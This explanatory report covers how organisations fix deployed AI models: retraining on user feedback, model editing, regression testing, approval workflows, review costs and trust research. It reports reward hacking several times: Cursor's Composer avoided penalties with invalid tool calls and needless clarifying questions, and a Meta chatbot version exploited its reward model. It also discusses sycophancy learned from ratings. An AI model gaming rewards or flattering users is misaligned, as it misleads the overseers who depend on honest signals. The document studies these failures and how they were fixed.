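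A harmless fault lasted even longer at OpenAI. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It began to trace the cause only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4. The cause was a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, which favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contributed about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. Training had also spread such metaphors to other modes. OpenAI could switch off the personality and remove the reward once it knew the cause, but finding the cause took several versions.

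### Training on users' accept and reject decisions

An organisation that collects feedback continuously can shorten the training cycle from months to hours. Cursor, an AI code editor now called Grok Build, does this with two models.

The first, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how accept and reject decisions become a reward. In a simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

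0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model receives the most reward by making suggestions that have more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. The training method needs data from the version it is improving, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The main benefit was that programmers saw fewer unwanted suggestions.

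The second model, Composer, is a coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, retrains the model and runs a set of tests. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version. In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and response time fell by 10.3 per cent. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error.

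Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways:

- Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures.
- The model could not lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

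In both cases, the fix was to change the scoring rules. If a person spent eight hours approving each version, the five-hour cycle would take 13 hours, and the reviewer might still miss a gradual fall in the rate of edits. People may be more useful reviewing the reward and watching for changes over many versions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users because, if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. But the GPT-4o update shows that this condition can easily fail. Whether code stays in a project is a better signal than whether someone liked an answer, though bad code can stay for months.

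### Slower cycles at GitHub and Meta

GitHub uses a slower process for a similar tool, which predicts a programmer's next edit. It tests candidate models offline, then has engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use them, and finally runs an A/B test. GitHub released updates in April, May and November 2025. Between the May and November releases, it rejected nearly 30 candidates because none was good enough to replace the May model.

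The November model showed programmers 24.5 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor. Its acceptance rate was 26.5 per cent higher, but programmers still accepted about 4 per cent fewer suggestions in total. Many may have preferred the change, since they also hid suggestions less often, but the acceptance rate alone would exaggerate the improvement. GitHub's *The road to better completions* warns that aiming for a high acceptance rate can favour short, simple suggestions. The company now also measures how much of the accepted code programmers keep.

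*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta chatbot model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them in about nine months after the public launch. It normally tested each one for a week, sending 10 per cent of traffic to the new version and 10 per cent to the old one. Seven of the eight increased users' engagement.

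In Meta's A/B test, version 12 reduced the depth of users' engagement by 2.9 per cent. The reward model had scored its answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7 per cent of the time on user conversations, an unusually high rate, but only 43.7 per cent of the time on internal ones. The new model had learned to exploit the reward model, so its high score was misleading. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two rates, or a rate above 65 per cent, as a warning. They base this limit on one failure, so it may not apply to other organisations.

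They also advise against training directly on thumbs-up ratings. Users often give these at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common, so a model trained on them may learn to flatter. Meta uses predicted ratings only to help select training examples. Its main measure, engagement, has a similar weakness, because people may talk longer to a chatbot that flatters them. The A/B tests therefore show that users engaged more, but not that the answers contained fewer errors.

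Meta's data also give a good reason not to wait too long between updates. A reward model trained on preferences collected up to 23 September 2024 matched people's preferences in 72.5 per cent of comparisons from its latest batch, but only 57.2 per cent from a batch dated 25 days later. Adding the new batch to its training raised the match rate on that batch to 72.1 per cent. In another test, training on conversations with the latest model instead of earlier versions increased engagement depth by 10.6 per cent.

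To correct urgent safety and style problems, Meta uses a small amount of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Meta also used this method, together with new fine-tuning examples and changes to the reward model, when its chatbot kept answering Hindi speakers in English. The rate of such errors on a difficult test set fell from 75 to 1.5 per cent.

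### Editing a fact inside a model

Retraining seems excessive if only one fact is wrong. Model editing replaces that fact by changing a small set of parameters and is intended to leave everything else unchanged. It might be suitable for correcting a drug's outdated maximum dose, which is the same for everyone, but not for updating one patient's current dose, which belongs in her record.

These methods work less well than early tests suggested. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, applied six of them to questions that a model had answered wrongly. On average, 38.5 per cent of the answers were right after editing, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier studies. Many of those studies hid mistakes that a user would see, because they gave the model the correct words of the answer as it wrote, then cut off its output at the length of the correct answer. When the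 researchers made 1,000 edits in sequence, the success rate fell to about 10 per cent.

An edited model may also learn to associate two words without learning the fact that connects them. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed a model's answer about an actor's mother tongue from French to English. When they asked it to complete a sentence about what her mother tongue was *not*, it still answered "English". All nine methods they tested failed on such negations. A similar error about medicines could be dangerous, because a model edited to say that patients can safely combine two drugs might also name the second when asked what to avoid with the first.

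Edits can also damage abilities that ordinary tests don't measure. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to a model and then asked it about facts the edits had not touched. Each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. After a cautious form of fine-tuning, the model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, was unchanged, but its accuracy on the questions with documents fell from 59 to 47 per cent. MEMIT, a common editing method, reduced it to 45 per cent. The test was deliberately hard, but a drafting assistant needs the same ability when a medication list contradicts a visit note.

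Anand also found that after 1,000 edits, three of five combinations of model and method did no better than guessing on MMLU. The edits still had a success rate of 100 per cent, so a team that tested only the edited facts would have missed the decline.

Newer editing methods preserve general abilities much better. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the damage to a few dominant patterns in the model's parameters, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Protecting these patterns substantially preserved general abilities in tests with up to 20,000 edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that models edited with two competing methods scored nearly zero on three language tasks after 100 edits, while models edited with its own method stayed within 1 to 2 per cent of their original accuracy after 500. *EngramEdit*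 (2026) retained more than 96 per cent of the original average score on six tasks after 5,000 edits, although the score on one task fell more than the others. General scores like these could still miss the loss of judgement that Anand found. For now, supplying the correct fact in a document or prompt is easier to check and reverse than editing the model.

### What fine-tuning can damage

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it used to do well. The seventh version of Meta's chatbot scored 50.5 per cent on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0 for the model Meta started from. Its score was also lower on a programming test (66.6 per cent, compared with 86.0) and a test of general knowledge (79.5, compared with 83.6). These drops may be acceptable in a chatbot for entertainment, but they would be serious in a coding assistant.

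*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour as well as skills. The paper finds that including some of the original training data, or similar text that the model generates itself, greatly reduces the loss but does not remove it entirely, because a model has limited capacity. Meta included some of the original model's later training data, but its chatbot still lost ability in mathematics and programming.

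Some apparent losses of ability after a fix are not real. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that models fine-tuned in Greek had forgotten almost nothing, and that an apparent decline in common sense came from the format of their answers. One family of models still scored 3.2 points lower in Greek after the researchers repaired its format, and the models had become worse at following formatting instructions. Before rejecting a fix, a team should therefore read some of the failed answers to see whether the model or the scoring is at fault.

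### Regression tests and gradual release

A small regression test can catch a large failure but will often miss a small one. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's instruction to give shorter answers caused a 3 per cent drop in quality on a broader set of tests. Suppose a model normally completes 70 per cent of its test tasks and a new instruction lowers this to 67 per cent. A tester who tries 50 tasks would see only one or two more failures on average. To detect the drop reliably, a team would need to run about 3,800 tasks on each version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

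Anthropic now requires every change to Claude Code's standing instructions to pass a broad set of tests for each model. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as customers. Anthropic will also release changes that might affect the model's intelligence gradually and allow time for problems to appear.

A change can also pass automated tests for the wrong reason. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes an AI agent that improves a search engine's ranking. The system keeps or reverses each change based on one measure of accuracy, without a person approving every step. Some changes improved the measure because they contained bugs, such as one that accidentally made the model larger. The team concluded that it also had to audit the code.

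Gradual release limits the number of people a bad fix can harm. If OpenAI had kept the GPT-4o update to 5 per cent of users until Sunday night, the total exposure before the first fix would have equalled about four hours for all users instead of 71. But fewer users would also have complained. OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group and misread the results, so a longer trial would have helped only if someone had measured sycophancy or read the conversations.

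A service with more traffic can also measure the effect of a correction sooner. Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so it can measure small changes in the acceptance rate within hours. A hospital that sends 2,000 replies a month cannot measure changes in rare errors that quickly. If a new prompt doubled the rate of wrong doses from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the hospital would need about 23,500 replies from each version to detect the change reliably. Even if every reply used the new prompt, collecting that many would take nearly a year. The hospital should therefore test the prompt beforehand on many cases in which the medication list and visit note disagree.

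### When a faster cycle reduces harm

Releasing a fix sooner stops the original error sooner, but leaves less time to find side effects. Suppose the error costs e per hour and a test takes t hours. There is a chance q that the fix has a side effect that the test would catch. If released, the side effect would cost s per hour for T hours before someone noticed and reversed it. The test is worth waiting for if

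q × s × T > e × t

If an error costs $100 an hour, testing the fix for a week before release costs $16,800. If the fix has a 10 per cent chance of causing a side effect that costs $500 an hour, releasing it immediately costs an average of $50 for every hour the side effect would last. Immediate release is therefore better only if the team would notice and reverse the side effect within 14 days. Good monitoring and fast rollback make it safer to release fixes quickly.

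Releasing the fix to only 10 per cent of users during that week would be little better than waiting, because the other 90 per cent would still have the original error. Gradual release suits optional improvements better. The GPT-4o update consisted mostly of optional improvements, so delaying it to investigate the testers' doubts would probably have done users little harm.

A company can also release new versions faster than it notices faults in them. If a fault takes three days to notice and the company releases a version every five hours, about 14 more versions may follow in that time, and each may learn from conversations that the fault has affected. The company then has to work out which version introduced the fault, and going back to the version before it also discards any good changes made since.

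Fast feedback may favour the wrong change. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a test of about five versions of a phone notification at a large online marketplace. The company wanted conversions, but the same-day signal the system used as its reward tended to favour the versions that led to the fewest. Measuring over a longer period reversed the relationship. Five versions are too few to prove a general pattern, but retraining every few hours on that signal would have made the notifications worse more quickly.

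Cursor may face a similar limit as its agents take on longer tasks. Users now usually respond to Composer's edits within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent when agents work in the background for hours. It should also become more informative, because users will judge a finished piece of work.

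## The engineering a review process needs

Suppose a patient asks for a refill of her amlodipine at 5 p.m. on a Friday. The hospital's AI assistant drafts a reply and prepares an order for 10 mg tablets. An automated check finds that the last visit note says 5 mg and escalates the case to her doctor, who won't see it until Monday morning. Software has to hold the order until then, show the doctor the conflict, carry out the doctor's decision exactly once, and keep a record that engineers can use to fix the cause.

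| Step | Component | Usual failure | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and save | Approval rule and a store of paused runs | A restart erases the run, or the pause never happens | Keeping old runs usable after updates |
| Queue | Review queue with deadlines | Nobody answers, or two people do the same case | Staff lists, deadlines and backup reviewers |
| Show the evidence | Review screen | The fact that matters is missing | A new display for each new tool or data source |
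| Record the decision | Decision log | The log omits the reason or the model version | Access rules and deletion dates |
| Resume | Code that carries out the action | It acts twice, or on old facts | Retesting when an outside system changes |
| Reuse the correction | Set of tests and training examples | The example lacks the input that caused the error | Removing outdated examples |

### Pausing and saving the order

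OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes the approval feature of the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A developer can mark a tool, such as one that orders refills, as always needing approval, or write a rule that decides for each call. If a call still needs approval, the SDK stops before running the tool and returns a list of pending approvals. The developer's program can save the paused run as text in a database and reload it days later, so no server has to keep running while it waits. An "always approve" choice lasts for the rest of the run, even after saving and reloading, so offering it for refills would be unwise.

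LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, works in a similar way. When a run reaches an interrupt that the developer placed in the code, LangGraph saves the run under an ID and waits until someone sends an answer with the same ID. An answer with a different ID starts a new, empty run. The saved copy should be in a database, because a restart would erase a copy held only in memory.

LangGraph pauses for human review by raising an exception, the signal programs use to report errors. If the surrounding code catches every error, it catches the pause too, and the request never reaches a reviewer. A team can check for this with a test that triggers a pause.

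Updates can also break runs that are already waiting. If engineers rename the refill tool on Saturday, a run paused on Friday may be unable to resume on Monday. OpenAI recommends storing a version marker with each paused run so that the matching code can resume it. For the JavaScript SDK, it suggests installing two versions side by side. Someone then has to remove the old version once the last run that needs it has finished.

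### Getting an answer in time

Phillip's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* lists the usual ways approvals fail: nobody answers, deadlines pass unnoticed, restarts lose the context, and the record of decisions has gaps. Teams often respond by adding a database, a scheduled job, a notification service and code to reconcile them, which leaves four systems to maintain. The guide instead uses Temporal, software that runs long processes and recovers them after failures, to keep the whole approval in one program whose timers survive restarts. Temporal also publishes an example for AI agents, in which a risky action waits for approval without using any computing power.

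Phillip's sample code sends reminders, passes an overdue request to a backup reviewer, and rejects the request if the backup doesn't answer either. Its default settings would not suit the hospital. Each reviewer has 24 hours, so the software would reject Friday's refill at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before the doctor returned to work. The first reminder is also due just as the first deadline expires. The hospital would need to count only working hours toward the deadlines or have someone on call.

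Long-running workflows also have to limit the size of their event histories. Temporal terminates a workflow whose history reaches 51,200 events. One approval generates only about 40 to 80 events, but a workflow that handles hundreds of approvals in succession has to start a new history before it reaches the limit.

Other products manage reviews of recorded runs. In LangSmith, a tool from LangChain, a team can write instructions and scoring criteria and set the number of reviewers for each item. LangChain's *Multiple annotators can review a run in LangSmith* describes reservations, which prevent a second person from reviewing an item unnecessarily. Langfuse's *Annotation Queues* describes a product that also stores corrected outputs and measures how often reviewers agree with an AI judge. A team that uses one of these products for live approvals may still have to write the code that returns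 each decision to the paused run.

### What the reviewer sees, and who else can see it

The doctor's screen should show the 10 mg order beside the sentence in the visit note that says 5 mg, and explain what approval will do. LangGraph lets developers specify the form of the answer, such as an approval button, a note and a numerical dose, and can reject answers in the wrong form. This would stop someone from entering text as a dose, but it would catch 50 typed instead of 5 only if the developer also set a limit.

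One case can leave copies of the patient's data in the paused run, the queue, the decision log and the test set. This problem is common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people who build AI agents, found that 69 per cent of deployed agents retrieve confidential data. OpenAI warns developers to keep secrets out of the application's context, because a saved run includes it. Developers can supply fresh context when the run resumes.

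A safer design saves only the patient's record number and loads the relevant part of the chart when an authorised reviewer opens the case. The doctor needs the doses, the allergies and the note, but not the patient's home address. Before the case enters a test set, staff should remove identifying details from the message and note as well as the name field.

Using outside reviewers adds a further risk to confidentiality. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the standard agreement between its customers and outside review companies contains clauses to protect the customers' confidential information, but these clauses do not reduce how much a reviewer sees. Google Cloud offered a review service that stored data in the US or the EU but used reviewers in India, so an organisation should ask both where the vendor will store the data and where people will read it.

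### Tracing a correction to the version that caused it

The doctor changes the order to 5 mg. The decision log should record who made the change, when and why, what the doctor saw, and both versions of the order. It should also record the versions of the model, the prompt and the software that collected the chart data. The system must save these when it writes the draft, because the hospital may have updated any of them by Monday. Phillip's sample log has fields for the time, the action and the person, but none specifically for the model or prompt version, so a team that reviews AI outputs would have to add them.

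Counting corrections by version can mislead unless the log also records how many outputs each version produced. Suppose doctors corrected ten doses in 5,000 drafts from one prompt and four in 500 drafts from its successor. The new prompt has fewer corrections, but its error rate is four times as high (0.8 per cent, compared with 0.2).

To find the cause, engineers can rerun the saved input several times, changing one component at a time. A newer model would probably still choose 10 mg from the old medication list, but adding the visit note should produce 5 mg. These reruns require access to the old model. One team that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed kept older models running beside new ones because upgrades could break its agent.

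### When reviewers disagree

A second doctor might want to see the patient before refilling a prescription. The software should let each doctor judge the case without seeing the other's answer, and hold the order until a designated senior doctor decides. It should log both answers along with the final decision so that people can later see that the case was difficult.

A majority vote may be enough for routine labels. If three reviewers are each right 90 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 97 per cent of the time. But voting triples the labour, and it won't help if all three reviewers make the same mistake because the screen doesn't show the visit note.

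Simple agreement rates can also hide a problem. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90 per cent of outputs and agree on 88 per cent. They would agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A team could have a second person review a random tenth of cases and track kappa over time. If it is low, staff should read the disputed cases before blaming the reviewers, since the instructions may be unclear.

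### Acting once, and on current facts

When the doctor approves the 5 mg order, LangGraph reruns the whole step that contains the pause instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. If that step sent something to the pharmacy before pausing, it will send it again. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or to make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect.

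The program may also send an order twice if the server crashes after the pharmacy receives the order but before the program records this. Phillip recommends attaching an idempotency key to each order, made from the workflow's ID and the name of the step. A pharmacy system that stores these keys can detect the repeat and ignore it. If the pharmacy's system doesn't support keys, the program can look for an existing order first, but two copies of the program could check at the same moment, find nothing and both send the order.

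A badly chosen key can block an action that should happen. In Phillip's sample code, resubmitting a document restarts the reminder numbering at one but keeps the same workflow ID. A notification service that discards repeated keys could therefore drop the first reminder after resubmission. For the same reason, the corrected 5 mg order needs a different key from the original 10 mg order.

Facts can change during the wait as well. Suppose an emergency doctor stopped the patient's amlodipine on Sunday. If Monday's screen still shows Friday's chart, the patient's regular doctor could approve a drug the patient should no longer take. LangChain advises re-reading outside information after a long pause, before making any change. The hospital should reload the chart when the doctor opens the case and again immediately before sending the order.

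To make the second check possible, the approval can list the facts it is based on, such as the current prescription, the allergies and the latest visit note. If any of these has changed, the program cancels the approval and returns the case to the queue. Checking the entire chart would be too strict, because a new phone number would require another review.

Some organisations record approvals in a separate system. LangChain warns that with this setup, a signal to resume means only that someone has returned to the task. The program still has to look up the decision, and should pause again if there isn't one. If anyone changes the request, it needs a new approval.

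### Turning the correction into an example

The doctor's correction can become a regression test or a training example. Either should include the patient's message, the outdated medication list, the correct dose and the visit note missing from the original prompt. The team should keep test cases out of training, since a model could otherwise pass by memorising the answer.

LangSmith can export reviewed runs to a dataset, but people still have to maintain it. Several teams interviewed by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues began with questions and agreed answers, then added cases from real use after experts had reviewed them. When medical guidance changes, some of those answers become wrong, and a good fix would fail tests that still use them.

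### How much reviewers should write

Reviewers can give more or less detail when they correct an output. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to review descriptions of short videos. Participants answered yes or no, marked incorrect words, replaced incorrect words, or wrote free text.

The 149 participants had a median age of 20 and could earn extra credit. Each used one feedback method for up to 100 clips in 30 minutes. Half the descriptions contained errors. The researchers excluded 13 people for low-quality answers and analysed the remaining 136. They scored most feedback by the share of a description's parts, such as the action and the object, that the person handled correctly. Yes-or-no answers scored either 1 or 0.

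Yes-or-no answers were fastest, followed by marking words. Replacing words and writing free text took longest, with no significant difference between them overall. Free text had the highest average quality. After the researchers converted the data to ranks, free text took 4.8 standard deviations longer than yes-or-no answers but scored only 0.8 higher on quality. Some of that gain comes from the scoring, which gave extra credit for correct details that a yes-or-no answer cannot include.

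Free text had lost its advantage by the final quarter of the clips, when people wrote it faster and its quality fell below that of marking or replacing words. A longer session might have made this worse.

The researchers then used the feedback to fine-tune two models that judge whether a description matches a video.

| Feedback | Accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy of Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
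| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

These results are only suggestive, because the test set contained just ten clips. The prompt also included a person's feedback on the description, so a model could do well by repeating that person's verdict without learning to check a video.

Shahriari and colleagues also tried using a language model to turn brief feedback into full sentences. This raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68 to 82 per cent when reviewers had replaced words, but lowered it from 65 to 26 per cent when they had answered yes or no, because the language model invented the details they had not entered.

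For the refill, the doctor could correct the dose in place, choose a reason from a short list, such as "medication list out of date", and add a comment if needed. Engineers would then know where to look, and the doctor would not have to write an explanation for every case.

### Feedback loops and other hidden debt

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warned that machine-learning systems can be quick to build but expensive to maintain, partly because of feedback loops. In a direct loop, a model influences its own future training data. If busy doctors leave a needless sentence in the assistant's drafts and the hospital trains on the replies they send, the next version will learn to write that sentence. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping some data free of the model's influence, which the hospital could do by having doctors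 write some replies without a draft.

In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. For example, an assistant's reply with the wrong dose might enter the patient's chart, and a second AI tool might include that dose in a summary. If the assistant later reads the summary, its own mistake will look like independent evidence. Labelling AI-written text in the chart would make such loops easier to detect.

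Quick fixes can accumulate too. Sculley and colleagues describe "correction cascades", in which one model learns to correct another's output and so depends on its errors. Simple rules can create the same dependence. If engineers write a rule that halves the assistant's amlodipine doses, and later correct the doses by adding the visit note to the prompt, the rule will turn a correct 5 mg into 2.5 mg. Each rule therefore needs an owner and a date for deciding whether to remove it.

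In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) apply 31 such problems to AI agents. They argue that agents can spread faults through shared memory and one another's actions. The analysis is conceptual and does not measure how much these problems cost.

### What is known about the cost

There are no good public figures for the cost of building and maintaining a complete review system. The closest evidence comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems in 2025, but did not report the money or staff hours spent on review tools. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74 per cent used human review. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had built their agent software themselves instead of using an outside framework, partly to connect it to their own data and systems. Two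 teams needed months to collect and label test data.

Some teams told the researchers that running the model cost very little compared with expert labour. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) reports how much model usage it took to label maintenance records, but notes that deployment also requires development, expert review, security and prompt upkeep. It did not measure the experts' time, so we cannot tell from its usage figures whether the system is cheaper than manual work.

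Packaged review software can be cheap. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI* lists a price of 3 cents per item for the first 100,000 items a month and 2 cents after that, excluding reviewers' pay. Three cents is half a per cent of the cost of a $6 check. But AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* says the service closed to new customers on 30 July 2026 and will get no new features. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original artificial artificial intelligence* reports that two related Amazon services closed to new customers on the same date. Google ended its own packaged service in January 2025. Customers of any such service should be able to export their decisions and examples, and should budget for the cost of moving.

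### When a spreadsheet is enough

A minimal process needs a spreadsheet and a random sample of each week's outputs. The spreadsheet can record each output's ID, the model and prompt versions, the reviewer's verdict, the correction and the reason. Patient data can stay in the hospital's record system. Checking 50 outputs a week at $6 each costs $15,600 a year.

If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, a weekly sample of 50 will include an error about every two weeks, which is enough to reveal common faults over a few months. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the sample would include only two or three errors a year. The process also cannot stop an error before it reaches a user.

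A full process can stop errors first, but its benefits have to cover the engineering. If the system costs K a year, the number of escalated outputs at which it breaks even is

K / (p × d × L − c)

where p is the share of escalated outputs that are wrong, d the catch rate, L the loss from an error and c the cost of a check. The table assumes that the system costs $100,000 a year, or about 830 hours of work at $120 an hour, that 2 per cent of escalated outputs are wrong, and that reviewers catch 90 per cent of those errors. The weekly sample costs the same under either process, so it does not affect the comparison.

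| Loss per error | Escalated outputs needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $200 | Never breaks even |
| $500 | 33,000 a year, or 640 a week |
| $2,000 | 3,300 a year, or 64 a week |
| $20,000 | 280 a year, or 5 a week |

The $100,000 is an assumption, and doubling it would double the volumes. The catch rate matters even more, because at 15 per cent the system would never pay for itself if each error cost $2,000.

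The full system is worthwhile when there are too many dangerous actions for a person to carry out by hand, or when cases pass between several reviewers and wait for days. High stakes alone do not justify it. With only five dangerous actions a week, the assistant could prepare each one and leave a person to carry it out. That gives the protection of advance approval without software for pausing, resuming and preventing duplicates.

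A team can also add the components gradually. It should record model and prompt versions from the first day, even in a spreadsheet, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later. It doesn't need a shared queue until reviewers start to duplicate or lose cases, or automatic pausing until the assistant can take actions that are hard to undo.

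## Whether human review earns trust

A hospital may pay for human review even if it catches too few errors to cover its cost, because patients and staff may trust a reviewed system more. That extra trust would be justified if the reviewers removed many of the errors. But trust can also change for other reasons. Someone who keeps correcting a system may come to think better or worse of it, and a patient may trust a reply more after reading that a doctor checked it, even if the doctor missed a wrong dose.

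Measured catch rates vary so widely that having a human reviewer is poor evidence that a system is reliable. Showing reviewers a model's answers may also help them less when the model is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, the kind that a risk score would send to a reviewer. Seeing the model's two candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was only 5 points and could have been due to chance.

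### How researchers measure trust

Most studies measure trust with questionnaires that ask how strongly people agree with statements such as "The system performs reliably". Others ask people to estimate how often the system was right and compare their estimates with the true figure. Still others observe reliance, which is what people do, such as accepting or rejecting an answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is a belief or attitude. People who trust a system too much accept bad answers, and people who trust it too little reject good ones, as developers do when false alarms lead them to ignore an automated reviewer.

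Like the override rate, an acceptance rate can mislead on its own. Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 80 are right. One user accepts exactly those 80. Another accepts 80 at random, including, on average, 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Both users accept 80 per cent of the answers, but only the first avoids relying on wrong ones. A study of whether trust matches trustworthiness therefore has to measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

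### What correcting a system does to people's opinion of it

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 online workers to review a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. The system was a simulation, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes. Everyone saw 90 photographs over three rounds, and the system made an error, such as missing a face, in 18 of them. One group only said whether each result was right. The other group also fixed the boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections.

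The people who fixed the boxes trusted the system less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy. The researchers found no sign that this depended on whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over the three rounds. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust scores.

The two groups also differed in that only the people who fixed boxes believed the system was learning. In July 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues reported an experiment that separates the effect of fixing boxes from the effect of that belief. They kept accuracy at 80 per cent and compared four groups, one for each combination of fixing boxes or not and believing the system was learning or not. Two of the groups came from the 2020 study, so the experiment is not an independent replication.

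Among the 107 participants, neither fixing boxes nor believing that the system was learning significantly affected trust scores. For the effect of fixing boxes on estimated accuracy, the published test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. People who fixed boxes rated the system's change over time more negatively, with a p-value of about 0.0495. The evidence for these two effects is therefore about equally weak, although only the second counts as significant.

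The paper's abstract states that correcting objective errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved, but this describes the 2020 results. In the new experiment, the system's accuracy never changed, and neither effect was significant. This does not refute the earlier finding, because if fixing boxes lowered trust by as much as it did in 2020, a study of 107 people would miss the effect about a third of the time.

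The other two experiments used text. A system classified passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook, and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. The researchers built in faults, such as making it treat "hardware" as a sign of history. One group reviewed the results without expecting the system to learn from them. A second group could correct the topic and rate the highlighted words, and a third could also choose better words. The second and third groups believed the system was learning from them, but it never changed.

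| Experiment | People | Task | Effect of richer feedback on trust | Effect on estimated accuracy | How accuracy seemed to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 | Faces | Lower (p < 0.01) | Lower (p < 0.01) | Broadly as it really did |
| 2026, first | 107 | Faces | Not significant | Not significant (p ≈ 0.057) | Fell, though constant |
| 2026, second | 144 | Text | Not significant (p = 0.43) | Not significant (p = 0.39) | Rose, though constant |
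| 2026, third | 94 | Text | Not significant (p = 0.23) | Not significant (p = 0.42) | Rose, though constant |

In the second experiment, everyone saw the passages in the same order, so the system might have seemed to improve only because of the passages that came later. The third experiment varied the order and used computer science students instead of online workers, and the students still thought the system had improved. If a hospital asks its doctors whether an assistant is getting better, they could therefore say confidently that it has improved or worsened when it hasn't changed.

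### Why people use a forecast they can adjust

Other research suggests that a chance to correct a system makes people more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict real students' percentile scores on a mathematics test. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

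In the first study, with 288 participants, 32 per cent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The second study, with 816 participants, varied the limit on adjustments. The share who chose the model was 47 per cent with no adjustment, 68 per cent with a limit of 2 percentiles, and 71 per cent with a limit of either 5 or 10. People seemed to want some control over the forecasts, even if it was limited.

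The model deserved this extra use, because its forecasts were better than people's own. In the second half of a third study, with 818 participants, average errors were as follows:

| Method people chose | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. People who could adjust the model did better mainly because they were more likely to use it, and Dietvorst and colleagues report that their adjustments often made its forecasts worse. Letting people correct a system can therefore lead them to rely on it more, even when their corrections don't improve it.

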